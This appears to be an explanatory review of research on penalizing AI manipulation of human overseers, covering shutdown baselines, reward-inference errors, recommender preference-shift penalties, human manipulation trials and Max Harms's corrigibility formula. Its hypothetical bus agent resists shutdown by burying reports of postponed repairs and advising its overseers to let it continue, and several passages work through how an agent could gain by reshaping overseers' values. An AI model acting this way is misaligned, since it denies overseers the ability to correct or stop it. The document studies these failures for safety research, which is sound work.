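Suppose the bus agent has run for a year without a shutdown. Every morning it sends a ten-page report that ends with advice to let it continue, and page nine mentions that it has been postponing repairs to the evening buses. Any of these overseers could have produced the record:

- A content overseer reads the whole report and approves of the postponements.
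- An inattentive overseer never reaches page nine, and would object to the postponements.
- A deferential overseer reads page nine and dislikes it, but assumes that the agent knows best.

| Overseer | Usual report | Postponements on page one | No advice to continue | Fully informed, using their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Inattentive | Continue | Shut down | Continue | Shut down |
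| Deferential | Continue | Continue | Shut down | Shut down |

The usual report does not influence the overseer who is content. It keeps the inattentive overseer from shutting the agent down because of where it puts the postponements, and the deferential overseer from doing so because of its advice. If the baseline is a report that puts the postponements on page one and gives no advice, the usual report should incur no penalty with the content overseer and the maximum penalty with either of the others. An agent that wrongly assumes the overseer is content misses the manipulation, while one that wrongly assumes the overseer is deferential is wrongly penalised for giving advice.

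Under a noisy-rationality model, the year of silence would imply strong approval. With a noise level of 1, an overseer who thought continuing was better by 4 units would have only about a 0.1% chance of going 365 mornings without shutting the agent down. At 6 units, the chance is about 40%. The model's estimate of an inattentive overseer's approval would therefore rise the longer they ignored the report.

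### What the baseline has to know

Designers could tell these three overseers apart by moving the postponements to page one on some mornings and leaving out the advice on others. This ambiguity therefore comes from missing data, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an ambiguity that remains even when the data are complete.

The theorem does not affect a baseline defined only by what the overseers would have done without the agent's influence. All rows in the table about brake faults predict the same decisions, so they give the same two probabilities of shutdown and the same penalty. An agent that could forecast behaviour perfectly could compute this penalty without knowing what the overseers want.

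However, designers may want a different baseline, because the plain one penalizes the agent for giving honest information. They could instead penalize only departures from what the overseers would decide if they were well informed and unbiased. This baseline depends on the overseers' values. After a brake fault, unbiased overseers who want safe buses would shut the agent down, while those who want dangerous buses would keep it running. The baseline probability of shutdown is therefore 1 under one explanation of the overseers' behaviour and 0 under the other, and no behaviour can show which explanation is right.

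The same difficulty arises with explanations more plausible than "dangerous buses", which few designers would take seriously. Even if designers knew exactly how the deferential overseer responds to every possible report, they could not tell from the responses which of two explanations is right. The overseer may want the agent off but be too easily impressed by its advice, in which case the advice is manipulation. Or the overseer may want whatever a good adviser recommends and sensibly treat the advice as evidence from a better-informed source, in which case it is useful information.

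An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper applies planners and rewards to manipulation. An agent "overrides" a person when it puts them in a situation where their decisions serve their own reward badly. But a manipulated person's behaviour also fits with them still being rational and now wanting something else. Even a small probability of that can justify manipulation. Suppose leaving the overseers alone is worth 10, and the agent is 99% sure that manipulating them would leave their real values unchanged. The agent could make them pursue something very easy to supply, which would be worth 500 if they then truly wanted it and 6 if they didn't. The expected value of manipulation is 10.94, so the agent manipulates them.

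The paper acknowledges that the definition also has no natural default, so an agent that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding them.

### Situations that the record does not contain

Even the plain baseline needs more than past behaviour if the agent's actions create new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much a decision-maker's past decisions determine its decisions in a changed environment. They wrote about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any decision-maker that picks the best option according to its beliefs and is right about the effects of its options in the original environment.

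In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two sets of beliefs that fit every past observation lead to opposite choices of treatment. The system's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Past behaviour can rule out an option in a new situation only if similar situations were common before. When the decision-maker has no other information about the case, the paper's condition implies that the situation must have held in more than half of past cases, averaged over the two options compared. Suppose a tenth of the bus agent's reports combined a fault with reassuring advice, and the agent then starts sending such reports every morning. By this standard, the old record could not rule out either decision. The limit assumes that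 nobody knows why the situation arose when it did, so a record of reports sent at random could reveal more. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that real overseers make.

### Small errors in the human model

A model of human decision-making used to infer values will never describe people perfectly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. They measured a model's error by how far its predicted probabilities for each action diverged from the real ones.

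In the worst case, a tiny error in the human model is enough to ruin the inference. Suppose people choose from a continuous range of actions. Then for any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose values an observer using the model would infer with a squared error more than half the largest possible. In the proof, this person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, but it may be more likely if an optimizing agent chooses which situations its overseers face.

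Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This roughly means that if an option starts to become less attractive as something gains value to a person, it does not become more attractive again as that value keeps rising. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has improved. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the model's error, where c measures how much a choice reveals about the person's values.

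For a noisily rational shutdown decision, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p)/β² across the opinions the overseers might hold, where p is the probability of shutdown. With a noise level of 1 and overseers known to be nearly indifferent, c is about 0.25 and the multiplier is 8. If they might be satisfied enough to shut the agent down on only 1% of mornings, c falls to about 0.01 and the multiplier rises to about 200. The inattentive overseer makes the same decision regardless of their values, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

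Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than these multipliers. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a larger, more distant one whose size the observer had to infer. Some of these simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others were short-sighted. As the bias grew, the inferred reward became steadily less accurate, without sudden failures. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed in more of the players' real behaviour.

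Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would be enough to identify the true reward if the human model were correct. Their results therefore don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who show that the human model can't be learned from behaviour alone.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about how people decide leave the inferred values usable. If the model assumes people are perfectly rational, any such mistake makes the values unusable. A noisy-rationality model still identifies the best action in each situation if people choose it more often than any other. The green header violates even this condition because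 it led the overseers to make the worse choice on 73% of mornings. The noisy-rationality model can rank every possible course of action correctly if it is wrong only about the noise level, but not if it is wrong about anything else, which agrees with the result of Milli and colleagues.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under all the standard models, a slightly wrong discount rate (the weight people give to the next period compared with this one) can cause a large error in the inferred values. They measure this error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true values rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake in the discount rate, the error is about 0.5 or more for some sets of values. The same holds for small errors about how actions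 lead to outcomes.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even when an observer knows exactly how people choose, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an amount that people gain on entering a situation and give up on leaving it. These gains and losses cancel out, so the potential never affects people's choices. The cancellation depends on the discount rate, so if the observer has the rate slightly wrong, a large potential leaves a remainder that can outweigh everything else.

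Suppose that stopping an agent today loses 100 units of value but prevents a loss of 103 next month. Overseers with a monthly discount factor of 0.96 value that prevention at 98.9 today, so they let the agent run. A model that assumes a factor of 0.98 predicts that they would stop it, since 103 × 0.98 is 100.9. Fitting this model to their decision leads to the false conclusion that they value the future loss at no more than about 102. An agent that plans with these inferred values and a factor of 0.98 will prefer to keep running, although stopping would be better under the overseers' true values and the same factor.

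Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between two sets of values. Two reward functions whose numbers are all small can be very close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own theorems describe worst cases, though, which they note an observer might avoid if it could exclude some values in advance. Designers can conclude from the two papers that a better human model will often improve the inferred values, but that a small modelling error does not guarantee a small error in a baseline built on those values.

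### The cost of treating bias as noise

*Human irrationality* compares the effects of different biases in twenty randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible rewards. Some overestimated their control over events, some were too optimistic or too short-sighted, and others weighed losses more heavily than gains. An observer that treated them as merely noisy could reach conclusions about their rewards that were worse than its initial guess, in which case it would have done better to ignore their behaviour.

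A grid world in the paper shows how this happens. A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. A noisy-rationality model assumes the person compared both, so it infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. Overseers who think only a week ahead could mislead the bus agent in the same way. If they tolerate worn brakes that will fail next year, the model will infer that they don't care about brake failure.

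The observer often did much better when it modelled the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also beat the noisy-rationality model when it correctly treated people as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. Designers may therefore gain more from finding out whether their overseers are inattentive or deferential than from measuring a noise level precisely.

An observer can learn more about someone's preferences from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, provided the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead left the observer's confidence in the true set at about 25%, where it started. Watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead raised it to about 50%, because this driver went off the road to overtake when speed mattered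 enough. Similarly, if a perfectly rational overseer never presses the button, the observer learns only that continuing is better than stopping. If the overseer is noisily rational, the observer can also learn how much better, because the rate of mistaken shutdowns depends on U.

People who are still learning may not reveal how strongly they prefer one action to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies learners whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can work out only which action these learners prefer in each situation. An agent also needs the strength of the preference to forecast how much persuasion would change a decision. It could infer that strength by assuming noisy rationality, but according to the paper, this model doesn't describe people of limited ability, because they would have to know every option's value exactly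 to make mistakes at the rates the model predicts.

### Options that the overseers did not have

An agent can also be wrong about what its overseers were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

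Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes through four grid worlds containing lava, while a robot made wrong assumptions about which routes they could have shown. The researchers sorted these mistakes into five classes, based on how the real and assumed sets of routes overlapped and whether the best route was available to the person. They then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real set.

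The median loss was zero in every class, and in one class the mistake helped slightly on average. The harmful class combined two errors. The robot thought the best option was available to the person when it wasn't, and it didn't know about some of the options the person did have. The average loss in this class was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, while no loss in the two most similar classes exceeded 1.64. In the worst cases, the person had picked the better of two bad routes, but the robot thought all the alternatives were better, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

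The bus overseers could mislead the agent in this way. Suppose a fault makes continuing worth −5 to them, but the only way to stop the agent also halts every bus, which is worth −8. They therefore let it continue. The agent does not know that stopping it would halt the buses, and wrongly believes they could have paused it for repairs, an option worth 0 to them. With a noise level of 1, overseers who dislike the fault would choose continuing over such a pause less than 1% of the time. If the agent started out undecided between these values and their exact opposite, this one decision would make it 99% confident of the opposite.

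Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming people have too many options rather than too few. If the agent had also considered that the overseers might be able to halt every bus, its confidence in the reversed values would have risen only to 88%. It would still be badly wrong, because it would still assume the overseers had a pause button when they never did. They also propose that robots could ask people which options they really had when a choice looks implausible.

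## Influence penalties in recommender systems and measured baselines in human trials

The tested penalty most similar to a shutdown penalty comes from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders with a penalty for changing what their users like. The users were simulated, so the researchers knew each recommender's true effect and could compare it with the estimate from a learned human model.

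### A user model learned from past choices

A recommender that maximizes engagement over a long period has a reason to change its users' preferences, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. To penalize this, designers need to know how preferences respond to recommendations, but their records show only what each user saw and chose. The method fills the gap in four steps:

1. The designers assume a rule for how preferences produce choices. The paper uses noisy rationality, so users tend to pick the items that suit them best, and pick common items more often than rare ones.
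2. They train a neural network on past records. Given a user's history, it outputs probabilities for the user's current preferences, and the choice rule turns these into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices.
3. They simulate a new recommender. The network predicts a user's preferences, the program draws a choice, adds it to the history and repeats. The average over many such runs is the estimated effect of that recommender.
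4. They estimate a baseline for each user. A second network works backwards from the record to the preferences the user started with, and a third predicts how those would have developed under a different recommender.

### The baseline and the penalty

Ideally, the baseline would be the preferences people would develop if they could see and consider all available content themselves. No such data exist, so the paper instead uses the preferences that develop under a recommender that picks content at random, and it calls these changes "natural preference shifts". It also uses the user's initial preferences as a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues criticized in 2023 because people's preferences change anyway.

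The researchers measure a recommender's distance from a baseline by taking how well each chosen item suits the user's actual preferences and subtracting how well it would have suited the baseline preferences. If a recommender turns a fan of cooking videos into a fan of gambling videos and then shows gambling videos, the distance is large because those videos suit the new preferences well and the old ones badly.

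The recommender maximizes engagement minus a weight times each distance. The weights in the experiments were equivalent to one third each:

E − ⅓(E − E₀) − ⅓(E − Eₙ) = ⅓(E + E₀ + Eₙ)

E is engagement, E₀ is how well the same items suit the initial preferences, and Eₙ is how well they suit the natural preferences. All three count equally. If the two weights added up to one, E would cancel out and the recommender would gain nothing by satisfying the preferences it had created.

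This distance can also be negative, when the items suit the baseline preferences better than the actual preferences. The recommender then receives a bonus, whereas the shutdown penalty cannot fall below zero.

### Results with the true user dynamics

In the simulation, each user's preference and each item's content were directions on a circle. An item scored 1 if the two directions matched and −1 if they were opposite. Users' preferences started near 130° and gradually shifted towards ones that they expected future recommendations to satisfy. Users chose most consistently when their preferences were near 80° and 270°, where their noise levels were 1 and 0.25 respectively. A recommender could therefore get the most engagement by moving users to 270°. Under random recommendations, they drifted towards 80°.

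The researchers compared a long-term recommender with a short-term one that considered only the next choice. They trained each with and without the penalty, at first giving it access to the true users. The scores are totals over a session, and the last column is the first score minus the third.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with natural preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
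|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender shifted users' preferences so far that its items suited their natural preferences worse than items picked blindly would have. The penalty cut that shift by 92%, but it also cut engagement by 30%, a drop the paper describes as slight.

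The penalty had much less effect on the short-term recommender, which could not account for how its present choices would shift preferences later. The agent in *Conservative Agency* that passed the off-switch test also had to look several steps ahead. But foresight is also why the unpenalized long-term recommender is so manipulative. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a case where foresight helps even without a penalty. A recommender that considers only the next click will show clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because users lose trust and click less.

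### Results with the learned user model

Real designers would have to calculate the penalty from the learned model. The researchers therefore scored the long-term recommenders with both the true users and the model, and trained a second pair entirely on users simulated by the model. The distances from natural shifts, again calculated from the paper's scores, were as follows.

| Long-term recommender | True distance | Distance according to the model |
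|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on true users, with penalty | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Trained on the model, no penalty | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained on the model, with penalty | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The model underestimated the influence of the two manipulative recommenders by 39% to 59% and overestimated that of the two careful ones, more than doubling it in one case. A single human model can therefore cause both missed manipulation and false penalties. The model still rated both penalized recommenders as less manipulative than both unpenalized ones, although it reversed the order within each pair. Training against the model reduced the true distance to 1.05, almost as much as training on the true users did.

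Part of this success may come from errors that offset each other. The model also underestimated the gain from manipulation, predicting engagement of 5.58 for the first recommender instead of 7.49. Suppose a company measured engagement on real users and used the model only to estimate the distance from natural shifts. Manipulation would then gain 2.21 units of engagement (7.49 − 5.28). The true distances differ by 7.87, so with a correct penalty the careful recommender would score higher at any weight above 0.28. The modelled distances differ by only 1.99, so the weight would have to exceed 1.11. At a weight of 0.5, the modelled penalty would therefore favour manipulation, even though that weight would be high enough with the true distances.

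The training records were also unusually helpful for modeling the baseline. In half of them, the recommender had shown a random selection 80% of the time, so the data included many users under conditions close to the baseline. By contrast, an agent that reports to its overseers every day has few records of how they decide without it.

The researchers also tested a wrong choice rule. They gave the model a mistaken account of how noise varies with preferences, and it still predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. Larger mistakes made the predictions worse. But the researchers did not train a penalized recommender with the wrong choice rule, so the paper does not show how such an error would affect the penalty. They also did not test a systematic bias, such as a tendency to pick the first item in a list.

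Designers might notice some wrong choice rules because those rules also made the model worse at predicting choices, which are observable. This check cannot distinguish between two rules that predict the same choices, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. According to an appendix to the recommender paper, different preferences can produce identical choices. The experiments avoided this problem by limiting the network's output to mixtures of smooth, bell-shaped distributions, which happened to suit the simulated users.

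Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could drop the choice rule by predicting behaviour directly and penalizing changes in it, but they would then have no estimate of what users want. A plain shutdown penalty already works this way, though it still requires predicting how overseers respond to an agent's actions.

### Doing nothing as the comparison

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues replaces the random recommender with a policy of always doing nothing. An AI's policy influences a person if it makes any possible series of the person's mental states, each with its own preferences, more or less likely than doing nothing would. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it influences the person in this sense.

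The definition does not measure the size of the influence, so a trivial change counts as much as a complete reversal. Designers also could not confirm from a limited number of observations that two sets of probabilities are exactly equal. To build a penalty, they would have to add a measure of the distance between them, as the 2022 paper does, and decide how much distance to tolerate.

The authors acknowledge that it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice, and defend the idea as useful mainly for theoretical analysis. They advise designers who can't define it to be especially careful about influence. It is hard to define for a recommender, because recommending nothing would defeat the system's purpose. Random recommendations are a workable substitute, but they still influence users. In the simulation, they moved users about 50° from where they began.

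Even a perfectly known baseline may not prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will urge him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. A recommender whose penalty weights added up to one could behave the same way, because it would serve only baseline preferences.

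The paper also proposes using the do-nothing policy to decide when an AI may influence a person. The AI may do so only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. This could permit some of the honest information that a shutdown penalty discourages. The bus overseers, for example, would probably want accurate test results both before and after reading them. But the rule forbids an action if even one version objects, and in several of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. The AI would also need a model of the person to list the possible versions. If the list included a version that could never exist, the rule might block something harmless, and if it left out a possible one, the rule might permit manipulation.

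An appendix outlines how designers might use records of many people to learn how preferences change. The method assumes that people in the same mental state have the same preferences and change in the same way, and that the records cover every state.

### A control group as a measured baseline

Researchers don't have to forecast a baseline if they randomly assign people to groups and measure what those who weren't manipulated decide. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this with 233 people. Each participant worked through three hypothetical problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a conflict with a friend. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI agent for at least ten turns.

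All the agents used the language model GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. One manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and another had the same goal plus a list of established persuasion strategies. The table gives the share of decisions that changed in each direction.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
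|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To the best option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

For changes to a harmful option, the differences from the neutral group have effect sizes of 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden goal), but the effect sizes match the table.

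If the harmful choice were to keep running an agent that ought to be stopped, the difference of 33 percentage points for purchases would correspond to a penalty of 3.3 with λ = 10. This calculation would not require a theory of why people changed their minds. The figure is imprecise because each group had only about 39 people. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the margin of error is about ±12 points, so the penalty could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.5.

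Participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for the control group. In the purchase problems, 87% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden goal found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

The neutral agent gave advice, so its group does not show what people would have chosen alone. The group is closer to the shutdown baseline that includes honest answers, but it may not match that baseline either, since more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option after neutral advice. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the language model may have affected this group.

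### A larger trial with a control group that had no AI

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement twice. In between, about a third read a set of cards and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. In half of the conversations, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides.

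| Topic | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For investments, the margin of error on the difference between the AI and the cards is about 6 points, half that of the earlier trial. However, the cards also favoured one side, so the trial measured how much more persuasive the AI was than other one-sided material. The cards for health supplements, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the other cards. Akbulut and colleagues note that this may partly explain why the AI seemed less effective on that topic. Using a control group therefore requires choosing a baseline, just as a forecast does, because the measured influence depends on what the control group sees.

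People's opinions also changed more than their actions. In the investment studies, 52% of the card readers put bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the AI. Donations to a policy campaign rose from 12% to about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Shutting down a system is an action, so a penalty based on changes in overseers' stated opinions could be too large.

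The AI used manipulative cues in 30% of its policy messages when instructed to and in 9% otherwise, yet the two versions often had similar effects. An agent's overseers therefore could not estimate its influence just by counting messages with such cues.

### Control groups for overseers

In the bus example, the city could measure the missing baseline by choosing a second panel at random from the same staff. This panel would make its own daily decision from the engineers' records, without hearing from the agent, and its rate of shutdown votes would be the baseline. The agent would then have no wrong forecast to steer its overseers towards, provided it could not influence the second panel.

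A trial can also expose a bad human model. The model with a noise level of 0.5 predicted that a report would lower the probability of shutdown by 0.76, when the real fall was 0.245. Forty mornings with the report and forty without, in random order, would usually rule out that prediction. A trial could also detect the effect of the pre-ticked review form, even if nobody suspected that people favour a default. That would take about 150 reviews with each version of the form, or nearly six years if the overseers met weekly. To detect a fall of 0.05, the limit in the earlier constraint, the city would need about 1,500 mornings with the report and 1,500 without.

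Averages can completely hide manipulation. In the appendix to *Human Control*, manipulation changes which overseers ask for shutdown but not how many, so a trial that compared total shutdown rates would find no effect.

A control group also cannot show what an individual overseer would have decided in the other condition, because on any given occasion that overseer either receives the agent's message or does not. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) partly addresses this by giving each of its 120 participants twelve tasks, some with manipulative responses and some with neutral ones. Researchers can then compare each person's decisions under both conditions, but the tasks differ, and an early manipulative response might still affect a later decision.

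Baselines are hardest to measure for rare and dangerous situations. Researchers can't expose people to serious harm, so both large trials used invented products and small or imaginary stakes. To apply the results to an emergency shutdown, designers would have to assume that overseers respond the same way in an emergency. That assumption can fail even between ordinary topics. A designer relying on the investment studies would have predicted that an AI with a covert goal raises the share of people who change sides by 27 points. For health supplements, the share fell by 6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

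## Max Harms's measure of corrigibility and its manipulation penalty

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a formula for measuring corrigibility. Corrigibility is roughly an agent's readiness to let people correct, modify or stop it. The formula penalizes an agent for changing people's values, which a control group cannot detect even when it shows that the agent changed its overseers' decisions. The penalty depends on a forecast of what people would have valued if the agent had done nothing, so an inaccurate model of human decision-making can distort it. Harms withdrew the formula in 2025 because of a different flaw.

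### Power multiplied by similarity

The agent chooses the policy with the highest score:

score = (power − power₀) × sim(V, V₀)

Power is the extent to which outcomes depend on the overseer's choices. The subscript 0 refers to a policy of doing nothing, so the first factor is the power that the overseer gains from the agent's policy, which Harms calls empowerment. V is the probability distribution over the overseer's possible values under the agent's policy, and V₀ is the distribution under the policy of doing nothing. Their similarity is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

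Harms included the similarity factor because an agent that maximized empowerment alone would completely reshape people's values if that gave them more power. Harms multiplied the two factors because there was no obvious way to weight them in a sum.

Power is also a difference:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v is a randomly drawn set of values, and v(d) is how good the outcome d is according to v. The outcome is d if the overseer chooses as someone with values v would, and d′ if the overseer chooses by another randomly drawn set of values, v′. The term v(d′) is how good d′ is according to v, not v′. E is the average. If the choice makes no difference to the outcome, the two terms are equal and the overseer has no power.

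Harms illustrates this with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average, compared with 13.3 if her orders came from random values, so her power is about 31. Her power rises to about 57 if her servants always bring what she orders.

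Servants who ignore her orders and infer her favourite food from her body language would please her even more, but her power would be zero. The formula gives this result because in both terms everything about the person except the choice, including body language, fits the values v′, so the servants bring the same food in both cases.

The random values come from a fixed distribution that favours simple values, regardless of what the overseer actually wants. Harms rejected using the actual distribution of people's values because an agent could then often raise the measured power by making those values more random.

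### What the human model supplies

Because the random values are fixed in advance, the agent can calculate power without knowing what its overseer wants. But it needs to know what the overseer would choose under each possible set of values, including any errors. In the example, this knowledge is the assumption that Alice orders her favourite food 90% of the time.

Getting the noise level wrong may do less damage here than in a shutdown penalty. If Alice really ordered her favourite only 60% of the time, her power would be about 15 with the unreliable servants and 27 with the perfect ones. Both figures are a little less than half their original values, so an agent that assumed 90% would still rank the two kinds of servant correctly. The ranking is no longer protected in this way if the agent's policies also affect how reliably she chooses.

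Omitting a bias from the human model is more serious. The green header from the bus example, for instance, makes overseers decide as if continuing were 2 units better than they think. Suppose an overseer might want the agent on or off, with 1 unit at stake either way and a noise level of 1. Without the header, the overseer gets the preferred outcome 73% of the time in both cases. With it, an overseer who wants the agent on succeeds 95% of the time, and one who wants it off only 27% of the time. If the preferred outcome is worth 1 and the other −1, the header cuts the overseer's power from 0.46 to 0.22. A human model without this bias would show no loss of power, and the similarity factor wouldn't detect the header either because it doesn't change anyone's values.

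Harms's measure does better with honest information. Test results showing that a fault has been repaired change what the bus overseers believe, but the overseers still want safe buses. A shutdown penalty counts the resulting change in their decision against the agent, while the similarity factor does not. This works only if the agent can distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can't do so from behaviour alone.

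The similarity factor also requires a forecast of V₀, which nobody can observe once the agent has acted.

### A wrong forecast of people's values

In this illustration, which is not from Harms, the bus agent's overseers come from a large panel. If the agent leaves the panel's values alone, 80% of the members care most about punctuality and 20% about safety. The agent knows this, but it wrongly forecasts that the split would have been 50/50 if it had done nothing.

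One measure of similarity is overlap, the sum of the smaller of the two shares for each value. If the agent leaves the panel alone, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If it persuades three-eighths of the punctuality group to put safety first, the real split becomes 50/50 and the overlap is 1.

| Policy | Real split | Forecast split for doing nothing | Similarity | Score if empowerment is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
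| Leave the panel's values alone | 80/20 | 50/50 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Persuade members until the split is even | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 10 |

The agent therefore gains by changing people's values to match its mistaken forecast, as it does with the wrong shutdown baseline in the bus example. It would do so even if the persuasion reduced the panel's gain in power by up to 30%. Harms also suggested a similarity measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Under that measure, leaving the panel alone scores 0.82 instead of 0.7, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

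This result assumes the agent knows people's actual values better than the values they would have had without it. If it used the same wrong model for both, it would believe the split was 50/50 either way, and leaving the panel alone would score 1. The assumption is also harder to satisfy here than in the bus example, where the agent could count shutdown votes. To learn people's values, it would have to interpret what they say and do, which it could also get wrong.

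Even with a correct forecast, the comparison can miss manipulation. Suppose the agent gets everyone who puts safety first to put punctuality first instead, and changes an equal number of people the other way. The split is still 80/20 and the similarity is 1, although 40% of the panel now have different values.

### Harms's objections to the comparison

Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" when publishing it. Penalizing manipulation is difficult partly because almost any act has a small chance of changing someone's values. Harms had earlier sketched a rule under which an agent lost 200 points for manipulation, so even a tiny change would have brought the full loss. Multiplying by similarity makes the penalty for a tiny change tiny too.

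The similarity factor still penalizes changes that people welcome. Harms gives the example of an agent that talks to someone about the history of philosophy. If such conversations moved the bus panel from 80/20 to 60/40, and the agent correctly forecast 80/20 for doing nothing, the overlap would be 0.8. The conversations would have to increase the panel's empowerment by 25% to offset this penalty. The agent might do better to hold the conversations and then, as Harms warns, brainwash people into unlearning what they had learned. A better human model would not remove this incentive, because the factor penalizes every departure from V₀.

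The comparison becomes stranger over long periods, because overseers would probably switch off an agent that did nothing and build another one. Harms points out that if the replacement would have gradually changed the overseers' values, the original agent has a reason to produce the same changes itself. To calculate V₀, it would have to forecast the replacement's design, the replacement's effect on people, and how the overseers would develop on their own.

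Harms also acknowledged that the formula does not guarantee safe behaviour when the agent's model of the world is wrong. This caveat also applies to errors in the agent's model of humans.

### Manipulation by other people

Readers of the proposal also pointed out that an agent required to keep people's values close to what they would have been without it can't protect them from manipulation by others. If a campaign would have persuaded half the bus panel to stop caring about safety, blocking it would move the panel's values away from V₀ and lower the agent's score, even if the panel had asked for protection.

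Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The agent couldn't even let people keep manipulators out with general-purpose tools it had supplied, such as a fortress. In the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them if it were absent.

Harms replied that the comparison should cover only the present moment. Suppose the agent has a minuscule chance of freezing in any given minute and otherwise works normally. V₀ would then be what people would value if the agent froze for this one minute, which is nearly the same as what they value now. An agent that had built a fortress last year could leave it standing, because a one-minute freeze would not remove the fortress.

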